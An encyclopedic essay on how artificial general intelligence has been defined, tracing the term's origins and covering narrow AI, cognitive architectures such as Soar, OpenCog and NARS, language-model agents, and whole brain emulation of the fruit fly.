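# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, from narrow AI to superintelligence

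## Where the term came from and what it was set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is not confined to one task or domain. People disagree about what else the term requires. Some researchers apply it to any program built to learn and reason across many subjects, however weakly. Others reserve it for a machine that matches people in every mental ability, or one that could do most paid jobs, and many people now use it for something well beyond human ability. The dispute matters in practice because several leading AI companies have made AGI their stated goal. In September 2026, George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, believed AGI might already have arrived. The phrase dates from 1997 at the latest, but the aim is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. The phrase caught on because most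 of the field had given up that aim.

### The founders' aim and the turn to specialised programs

In the summer of 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for a grant to run a two-month, ten-man study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following year. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces their conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture was not limited to one kind of problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that people adopted the new name quickly and without a formal definition. He also quotes the applicants' view that the main obstacle was their inability to write programs that took full advantage of their computers, not the computers' capacity. Confidence was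 still high a decade later. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work humans can do by 1985.

The early programs were general mostly in name. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into subgoals and kept splitting those until simple rules of thumb could handle each piece. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel object that these are not really general problems, and that the program learned nothing from solving them. They have similar doubts about Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the mid-1980s to write down all of common sense in formal logic. They consider the knowledge Cyc produced useful, but only a small part of what a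 mind needs.

The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that mainstream researchers moved to particular domains and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved so hard to achieve. By the 1990s the wider ambition had become an embarrassment. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later did the most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

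The turn also had a reasoned defence, which was that if intelligence has parts, solving them one at a time should bring the whole nearer, and each solution is useful in the meantime. Pennachin and Goertzel grant some of this, but they object that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation often differs greatly from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so good parts may not combine into a working mind. This disagreement is about engineering, and definitions alone cannot settle it.

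### Narrow AI

The specialists built what is called narrow AI, a system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, but cannot apply that ability to other tasks.

A conventional chess engine consists mainly of a representation of the board and pieces, a routine that lists every legal move, and a function that scores any position. To choose a move, it plays out sequences of moves and replies many steps deep, scores the positions at the end, and selects the move that leads to the best score its opponent cannot prevent. This procedure is enough for superhuman play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with a version of it in 1997, and later engines are far stronger.

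A chess engine cannot play draughts at all, even though the game can be played on the same 64 squares. Draughts pieces move diagonally, capture by jumping, and must capture when they can. The engine's routine for legal moves contains no such moves, and its scoring function assigns values to knights and exposed kings. A programmer could keep the search procedure and write new rules and a new scoring function around it, but then the programmer has carried the skill from one game to the other. A child who plays mediocre chess already has the habit of looking ahead, and can play legal, though probably poor, draughts after a few minutes of explanation. The engine is far better than the child at chess, but it cannot transfer its skill to another game.

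One learning method can serve many problems, but each system trained with it may still be narrow. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains this by distinguishing the generic from the general. Neural networks are generic because people can train them on any problem of a suitable shape, but a network trained only to read handwriting can't spot tumours. The breadth comes from the method and the people who apply it.

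### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest known definition of AGI comes from Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. The paper is about what would happen to the balance of power if factories could copy themselves and weapons production could run without people. Gubrud argued that people limit the pace of an arms race because they tire, make mistakes, and resist being herded into senseless wars. Automation had never removed this limit, he wrote, because it lacked "a general replacement for the human brain".

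Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Engineers might model such systems on the brain but need not, and the systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require.

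Gubrud's test is therefore whether an army or a firm could use the machine in place of a person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a statement about cognition than it was. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps those words and notes the definition's setting in international security. Both omit the word "advanced". Gubrud was defining *advanced* AGI, which allows for a general machine that falls short of the human brain.

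He also doubted that AI would stop at the human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence could work without rest and directly use fast calculation and databases, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years. He expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence.

### Legg's suggestion and the Goertzel and Pennachin book

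Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time. Present usage comes from a book title. Around 2001, Goertzel and Pennachin began collecting chapters from researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he told Luke Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

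The participants give different dates for the suggestion. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, puts it at "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. These are recollections, some of them decades old, but a manuscript by Yudkowsky helps with the dating. It carries a 2002 copyright line and is labelled as a chapter for a forthcoming volume called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase was therefore in the subtitle by 2002, when the book still had its working title. The suggestion could have been made in either year, but not later.

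It is also unclear who proposed the term. In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, from 2020, Goertzel could not say whether it was Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor. Voss told Intel in an interview that the three of them chose it together. Goertzel named Legg without hesitation in two earlier accounts, which deserve more trust than the later one. A shared email discussion would explain why more than one person remembers inventing the term.

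The book came out in hardback on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, so careful writers cite it under either year. Goertzel has repeatedly and mistakenly given the year as 2005.

Dictionary.com dates *artificial general intelligence* to 2005–10, at least eight years after Gubrud's paper used the term. A date of 1989 also circulates, but Goertzel, Burnell and colleagues, and METR cite no text from that year, and Goertzel asked his readers to send him anything older than Gubrud. On their evidence, Gubrud's paper is the earliest use with a known author and meaning. An older one could still turn up, as happened with "artificial intelligence". The Oxford English Dictionary traced that term to the Dartmouth application of 1955 until Fred Shapiro (2026), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, found it in a 1947 paper-industry magazine, describing a calculating machine. An older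 use of "artificial general intelligence" would matter little, since the current usage comes from the book and not from Gubrud.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) define AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such a system can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it "didn't know about" when its makers built it. The preface contrasts AGI with narrow AI, using chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples of the latter. It opens with Minsky's complaint that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

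Goertzel and Pennachin used the same term as Gubrud for a different idea. Gubrud's definition sets a human benchmark and places no conditions on the machine's internal organisation. Theirs requires self-understanding, autonomy and learning, and sets no human benchmark. They rejected the label "human-level intelligence" because, they argued, people's abilities vary so much that nobody could say what the human level was for a system built very differently. A tireless machine that did every job in a factory by following fixed knowledge might meet Gubrud's definition but not the one in their preface, while a slow, childlike learner with some understanding of itself would meet theirs but not Gubrud's. The term therefore had no agreed meaning even before the later disputes over it.

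The book gave the field a shared name. By Wang's count, about forty researchers came to a first workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had kept their ambition to build general intelligence private because they feared for their reputations. He never much liked the name, pointing out that no real intelligence is fully general and that "intelligence" has no settled definition. But the name clearly referred to a kind of AI, and it echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists infer from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

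### Strong AI and the machines of fiction

Goertzel rejected an existing term, "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had used it in 1980 for a thesis he opposed, that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. He used "weak AI" for the more modest thesis that computers are useful for studying minds. Both theses concern how programs relate to minds, not how many tasks a program can do. A machine that ran every factory and hospital without having a mind would be an AGI by Gubrud's definition, but it wouldn't support strong AI. Conversely, strong AI would be proved true by a program that truly understood one small subject and nothing else, even though that program would be as narrow as a chess engine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil nevertheless used "strong AI" for roughly what is now called AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite, and this looser usage survives. Goertzel also objected that the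 natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is a needlessly insulting word for a system like Deep Blue.

Fiction had meanwhile given the public its own picture of a general machine. *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Mullins, 2022) quotes a 1951 issue of *Startling Stories* in which the robot Grag is a metal giant with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films were also equal to humans, but had hostile aims. These machines are characters with their own aims and, usually, awareness. Pennachin and Goertzel came close to this picture when they described software with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings", though Gubrud had expressly said that such things were not required.

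### Generality and performance

Much confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and performance as a single measurement. Generality is the range of tasks or environments in which a system performs adequately. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, and the first large language models, which could barely put a paragraph together but would attempt almost any task that could be put in words.

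A large language model is a neural network that develops broad abilities through training on a narrow task, predicting text. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into short pieces, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can write by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

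Predicting the next word is a single task, as chess is, but the text to be predicted can be about anything. Guessing the next word of a chemistry lesson takes some knowledge of chemistry, and guessing the end of a detective story takes some idea of motive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggested to Musser that language is for this reason "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Whether or not he is right, language models count against part of what Pennachin and Goertzel said about specialised work, because the broadest systems yet built grew out of a single well-defined task and not out of the integrated designs in their book.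 Pennachin and Goertzel did allow that success might come from methods unrelated to any they described.

Early writers on AGI distinguished the generality of an intelligence from its level. Yudkowsky expected a successful project to begin with a "primitive general intelligence" that had all its parts but was, in his word, imbecilic. Goertzel later formalized the two measures separately. People now commonly conflate them, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence.

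Generality comes in degrees, and humans are not at the top of the scale. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Generality can also refer either to what a system does now or to what it could eventually do. Wang and Goertzel took the second view when they wrote that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". On that view, a system that has learned little so far may be more general than one with a thousand fixed skills.

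The main readings of the term weigh these things differently, and each counts something else as the achievement:

- For the research community that gathered around the book, it is a machine built for general intelligence as a whole, even if its abilities are still feeble.
- For proponents of whole brain emulation, it is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces that brain's behaviour.
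- Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter look for success in reaching goals across a very wide range of environments.
- A reading centred on learning looks for efficiency: new skills gained from little experience and little built-in knowledge.
- The human-level reading asks for a match with people across the range of their cognitive abilities.
- The economic reading asks whether the machine can do most of the work that people do for a living.
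- At the upper edge, where AGI shades into superintelligence, the achievement is to exceed people greatly in virtually every domain.

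## AGI as any machine built for general intelligence

The researchers who adopted the name in the 2000s used it for a research aim that they did not define exactly. Wang and Goertzel (2012), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the theory of the field, describe AGI as research that treats intelligence as "a general-purpose capability", one that can extend to fundamentally new areas. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, had put it more briefly as "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel add that the precise definition of AGI is part of the field's subject matter. Their contributors agreed on neither the goal nor the method, but they shared the view that AI is one problem rather than a group of loosely related ones, and that researchers could already work on it directly.

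Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, separates this broadly defined field from the rest of AI with the "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation differs in kind from building narrower ones. If narrow systems can become general through steady improvement, the hypothesis is false and the field has no separate subject. Goertzel observes that people who came to AGI through the recent success of neural networks tend to expect this.

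### Four families of design

In the survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) sorted the field's designs into four families. He took three from a 2008 survey by Włodzisław Duch and added the universalist one.

- Symbolic designs store knowledge as explicit statements and produce behaviour by manipulating them. Lenat's Cyc is an example.
- Emergentist designs rely on simpler processes, such as adjustments inside a neural network, to give rise to symbols and reasoning. Goertzel now puts large language models here, though engineers plan the layout of these networks closely.
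- Hybrid designs combine the two. OpenCog, which Goertzel co-designed, is one.
- Universalist designs begin with an ideal agent that would need impossible amounts of computing power, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, and look for a version that can run.

The line between symbolic and hybrid systems is not sharp. Soar, one of the oldest systems in the field, stores most of its knowledge as symbols but attaches numbers to them. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) notes that Soar and ACT-R, a comparable system, both mix symbolic and numerical methods, but only ACT-R's developers call their system a hybrid. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) lists both as hybrids.

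The families describe how people build a machine, which is a poor guide to what it will be able to do. In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist system. By 2023 he had withdrawn the claim about language, and language models have since made the claim about reasoning outdated too.

### A decision cycle in Soar

Much of the community's work went into cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs of memories, processes and control rules meant to produce all of a mind's abilities together. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge. John Laird has worked on Soar since the early 1980s, and Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) analysed it "as a basis for general intelligence"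 years before anyone used the name AGI.

Soar has a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories. Procedural memory contains skills in the form of if-then rules, semantic memory contains facts, and episodic memory contains snapshots of past situations. The unit of decision is an operator, which is an action or a step of reasoning that the system could take next. Suppose that a household robot running Soar has to serve tea, and that there are two mugs on the counter, one clean and one stained. Each pass through the decision cycle has five phases:

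1. *Input.* The vision software adds facts to working memory: there are two mugs on the counter, one is clean and the other is stained.
2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, and many can fire at once. One rule works out that both mugs are within reach. Another proposes an operator for each reachable mug, "pick up this mug", so there are now two proposals. Further rules may add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that the system should reject one.
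3. *Selection.* A fixed procedure weighs the preferences and picks one operator.
4. *Application.* Rules that match the chosen operator carry it out, here by writing a command for the arm.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the command to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

If the robot has no rule for choosing between mugs, selection fails. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a substate, a separate workspace where it runs the same cycle to work out which mug to choose. Rules in the substate can use the robot's model of its own actions to simulate pouring tea into each mug. Another rule marks tea in a stained mug as a failure. The substate then passes a preference for the clean mug back to the original state, which breaks the tie and lets the arm move.

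Soar learns from the episode through chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the preference and collects the facts they tested in the original state. These facts become the conditions of a new rule: if the task is to serve a drink, and the proposals include a clean mug and a stained one, prefer the clean one. The new rule does not include the colour of the mugs, because no rule tested it. The next time the robot makes tea, the new rule fires during elaboration and no impasse occurs.

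Laird describes two other kinds of impasse. One occurs when no rule proposes an operator. The other occurs when Soar selects an operator that no rule can carry out directly, such as "fetch". The substate then breaks that operator into smaller ones: remember the present location, find the object, go to it, pick it up, and return. Soar can therefore plan without a separate planning module.

Soar does not use chunking when a choice depended on numerical preferences, such as those it learns from reward, because the same reasoning might produce a different result another time. The new rule also repeats any errors in the reasoning it summarises, so a robot with a mistaken model of tea would learn a mistaken rule.

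Soar is general in the sense that the same machinery would serve for arithmetic or for flying a simulated aircraft. But according to its manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds procedural knowledge. A newly installed copy of Soar therefore counts as AGI research on the broad reading but would fail every other definition of the term.

### OpenCog and NARS

Soar runs everything through one cycle of operators, whereas OpenCog applies several different methods to one shared store of knowledge. The store is a large graph in which links can join other links as well as single items. The methods include logical reasoning, neural networks, and an evolutionary procedure that breeds and selects small programs. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) also includes clustering and attention in its high-level design. In the tea example, a logical process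 might infer from stored facts that guests dislike stained mugs, while the evolutionary process improves a short program for gripping handles and the attention process prioritizes facts about mugs over facts about the garden.

Goertzel justifies this arrangement with a hypothesis he calls cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence needs processes that help one another when one gets stuck. For example, a logical search with too many possible steps could use patterns that another method had found in the same graph to decide which steps to try. The hypothesis is hard to test one part at a time because, if it is correct, the parts will look unimpressive until they work together.

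Pei Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is built entirely on a single reasoning technique. Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A payroll program has limited memory, but its programmer can establish beforehand that the memory is enough. NARS must accept questions it was not prepared for, at any moment, and answer them without time to consider everything it knows.

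NARS therefore treats no belief about the world as final. It stores each belief with two numbers based on the evidence so far:

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Here *w* is the total amount of evidence, *w*⁺ is the part that supports the belief, and *k* is a constant, usually 1. If the robot has taken four mugs from the dishwasher and three were clean, its belief that dishwasher mugs are clean has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. After forty mugs, thirty of them clean, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is 40/41, about 0.98. Confidence never reaches 1, so new experience can always change a belief. NARS also divides its time among many questions by priority. It gives the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later, whereas Soar stops at an impasse and works until it can decide.

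According to Wang's online introduction, the difficulty in joining separately developed functions is making their theories and techniques compatible. A system built on one technique avoids this problem, but the technique may not be general enough.

### Why Wang rejects the human level

Wang distinguishes five levels of description at which researchers can try to reproduce human intelligence: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the ability to solve particular problems, a set of mental functions, and a general principle of rationality. He places Soar at the level of mental functions and NARS at the level of rational principles. He argues that the best way to reproduce intelligence at one level is usually a poor way to reproduce it at another.

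Human-level performance is a standard for behaviour and problem-solving, so it is the wrong test for a theory about principles. A machine with a different body and history would adapt to different things and act unlike a person, even if it worked on the same principle. Wang notes that critics call the usual standard, solving every problem humans can solve, anthropocentric and behaviouristic. For NARS, he takes "general" to mean that the system can *try* any problem it can represent, though it may not succeed.

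Wang's definition separates intelligence from skill, so a system can be intelligent but incompetent. The definition also excludes highly competent systems that don't adapt, even a program that solved every practical problem by fixed procedures. Wang accepts this consequence, but people who care about AGI because of what it could do will find it hard to accept. He also concedes that critics find his reading vague and unintuitive.

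### The 2012 roadmap

Other members of the community thought the field needed common milestones and were willing to use people as the reference point. Twelve of them, including Goertzel but not Wang, developed a plan in connection with a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Their paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), placed the milestones on a map of child development. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's control of its movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from their culture's tools.

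They took a list of requirements for architectures from Laird and Robert Wray and changed its first item. The original called for a fixed structure across all tasks. The new version allowed the structure to change, even dramatically, as long as the system made the changes itself and new tasks did not require anyone to reprogram it. They then described these scenarios:

- *Video games.* The system learns a wide range of games, including ones its developers have never seen, from picture, sound and score alone.
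- *Preschool.* A robot or virtual character plays, builds and talks in a nursery, and examiners give it versions of the tests that psychologists use with young children.
- *Reading.* The system works through the school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the usual assessments.
- *Stories and scenes.* It retells a written story as a film sequence, or describes a film in words.
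- *School.* It joins a real high-school class through a virtual character. Examiners also assess how it gets on with the other students and whether its presence affects their learning.
- *Coffee.* A robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. The test comes from a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple.

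The article lists seven scenarios. The seventh point on its map is full human-level AGI, for which it uses Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines could do most paid jobs.

Adams and colleagues saw that a builder could pass any list of tasks with what they call a "big switch statement", meaning a separate narrow program for each task and a simple selector that chooses among them. To prevent this, they defined tasks broadly, drew the setting from a wide class (any preschool, not one that the builders know in advance), and included tasks that require learning. They also listed fourteen areas of competence, among them perception, memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. If a system did well on tasks covering 25 per cent of these areas, in several scenarios, its builders could claim interesting progress. At 50 per cent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent they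 could say they were almost there.

These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on how one divides up the areas. Adams and colleagues call their list intuitive and probably neither necessary nor sufficient, and they conclude that there is no obvious way to turn the scenarios into a precise measure of progress. But the roadmap did achieve its main purpose, which was to give researchers with incompatible designs something to compare.

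### Language-model agents as architectures

A language model on its own turns one stretch of text into another. Since about 2023, developers have wrapped such models in a harness, which is software that supplies memory, tools and instructions. Typically, the harness gives the model a goal, a record of recent events and some retrieved notes. The model writes the next action, the harness carries it out, and the result is added to the record for the next round. This closely resembles a decision cycle, with the record serving as working memory, the notes as long-term memory, and the model both proposing and selecting actions.

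Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, argued that general intelligence would come from integrating memory and reasoning in modular systems, not from scale alone. A harness can supply, from outside the model, several of the things they found missing, such as persistent memory. Cognitive architects had long made the same argument, but in this version a language model is one of the parts.

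The resemblance can be superficial, however. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) point out that a component labelled "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log, a searchable store or a library of skills, which all behave differently. They compared ten older architectures with eight families of agent software and forty-two specialised systems, and scored how fully the newer systems realise each older mechanism on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means a similar idea or label, 3 means an event triggers the mechanism automatically, and 4 means experience changes how the mechanism works in future. They found at least one modern counterpart at level 4 for six of the ten architectures, including Soar and ACT-R. Three more reached level 3, and Hearsay-II, an early system in which specialist programs shared a common "blackboard", reached level 2.

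Each score rates the best example of a single mechanism, not a whole architecture, and rests on one person's provisional coding. The missing combinations are more informative. Some agents classify their errors and look up a remedy, others can branch off and reverse their steps, and others change their later behaviour after a failure. Fan and Lan found none that, like Soar, recognises a particular kind of impasse, solves it in a protected workspace, and turns the solution into a rule with the right conditions, all in one connected sequence. Soar's rule fires whenever its conditions hold, whereas an agent that has served tea in a stained mug may save a note about it, which helps only if the harness retrieves the note and the model follows it.

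Some researchers have combined cognitive architectures with language models. In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that reaches an impasse describes it to a language model, and chunking stores the answer as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar's rules from ordinary language. Both address Soar's old weakness, that somebody has to supply its knowledge. They also introduce a new one, because chunking can preserve a bad answer as reliably as a good one. *CogRec* makes recommendations to users, which shows that an architecture designed for general intelligence can be used in a narrow product.

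By Laird's description, a language model in a harness is a cognitive architecture if the same arrangement of memory and control serves every task and lets the system build on what it learns. Many current agents meet that condition at least in part. An agent whose developers rewrite the harness for each new job does not, and it also fails the roadmap's requirement about reprogramming. Goertzel's objection to language models in 2023 was about the range of their abilities. He called the models of that time "closed-scope" because their abilities covered a vast but fixed range of tasks found on the internet. He thought they could form a significant part of a human-capable system without being one themselves. Better memory or planning would answer his objection only if the system could then handle things unlike anything in its training.

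### Whether an aim can serve as a definition

The main objection to the broad reading is that it describes a goal but gives no way to tell when anyone has achieved it. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the reading's own supporters. Wang writes that, without a consensus on measurement, claims that AGI has arrived are only personal opinions. Goertzel's 2014 survey concluded that tests for full human-level AGI might be fairly simple to set, such as requiring a robot to graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial. Even these simple tests come from the human-level reading, since the broad reading provides none of its own.

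Goertzel replies that biologists have no agreed definition of life, yet they still study viruses and make new organisms that are partly lifelike. This comparison works for a research field, which can start from clear cases and argue about borderline ones later. It does not help determine whether a particular company has built AGI, because that question is about a borderline case.

Wang answers that intelligence comes in degrees, so the useful question is how much of it a system has. Measuring that requires a scale, and different definitions produce different scales. At least one researcher in the community, Wang himself, does have a definite criterion, and a small working version of NARS could meet it today. But it is a poor milestone, because even a feeble system could easily meet it, and the public would learn almost nothing from that about what machines can do.

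Taken literally, the phrase "built for general intelligence" also makes AGI depend on what the builders intended. If a company set out to make a better autocomplete program and ended up with a machine that could learn any subject, the definition would exclude that machine but include an inert copy of Soar. Hardly anyone would accept that result as a way to classify machines, though going by intent is sensible when deciding which papers belong at a conference. The broad reading can therefore define a field of research, but anyone who wants to call a finished machine an AGI has to add a standard for what the machine can do.

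## Whole brain emulation and whether a copied brain counts

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. If the brain belonged to an ordinary adult, the result would be a general intelligence that nobody had designed. It could hold a conversation, learn a trade and find its way round an unfamiliar kitchen, even if its builders didn't know how it did so. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Nobody has yet completed an emulation of any animal's brain, but the idea is still a useful test for definitions of AGI because it separates what a machine can do from how it came about.

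### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Treat the brain as a system whose state *x* changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and whose output *O* depends on its state by a rule *g*:

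*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its rule *f* is also the same once the two sets of states are matched up. A copied brain probably can't meet this standard strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from a nearly perfect copy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

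The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. Large language models are closer to the diary model because they learn from what people have written, not from the brains that produced it.

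### From tissue to a running model

The first stage is to preserve and scan the brain, which destroys it with present methods. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it up and photograph it under an electron microscope. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought a human emulation would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes this process for a fruit fly whose map appeared in September 2026. Researchers cut its brain and nerve cord, together the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces. With seven microscopes running for a year, they scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off an extremely thin layer, and scanned again.

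The second stage is to reconstruct the wiring as a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Software follows each neuron from image to image and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons, and people correct the mistakes. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the labour for this one fly at the equivalent of 44 years. A connectome is static, like a circuit diagram, so a simulation also needs rules for how the parts behave.

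Those rules are the third stage, and the map supplies only some of what they need. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in about the simplest way possible. They gave every neuron in a model of the fly brain the same properties and scaled every connection by one constant, which they found by trial and error. Leaving out delays, the input to neuron *i* at any moment is roughly

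input*ᵢ* = *c* × Σ*ⱼ* *Aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*

where *Aᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* is inhibitory, *sⱼ* is 1 if *j* has just fired and 0 if not, and *c* is the constant. Suppose that a neuron receives 12 synapses from an excitatory neighbour and 5 from an inhibitory one, and both fire. Its input is 7*c*. This pushes up its voltage, which otherwise leaks back towards a resting level, and if the voltage crosses a threshold the neuron fires in turn. Crude as it is, the model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

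Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, want researchers to record the living animal's brain activity and to switch particular neurons on and off. Researchers could then use the recordings to determine the missing values instead of guessing them, and later to check the model.

The last stage is to run the model with a body and surroundings, real or simulated. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, did this for the fly in March 2026. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. The program turns tastes and touches in a virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

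Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a simulation of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, said that a random network connected to the body in Eon's way might do as well. Shiu agreed that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

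Eon's own description supports the critics on walking. Separately trained controllers move the legs, and the brain model steers them through a handful of the more than 1,000 command neurons in a real fly. The virtual fly's vision hardly affects its behavior, and hunger, hormones and learning are mostly missing. The feeding and grooming results are better evidence, because Shiu's brain model had produced the relevant neural activity before anyone attached a body to it. But they concern only a few reflexes, and Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly.

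### How fine the copy must be

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which one could model a brain. Level 1 models functional modules, which they label "Classic AI". Level 2 models connected brain regions, and level 3 models groups of neurons. Level 4 models individual neurons that fire, as in Shiu's fly. Level 5 adds the electrical machinery of the cell membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. The higher levels add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions at level 11.

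Whole brain emulation depends on the hope that brains have scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop mattering. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old games console can copy the console's logic and ignore the exact currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict the large swirls without calculating the small ones. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulating them is infeasible.

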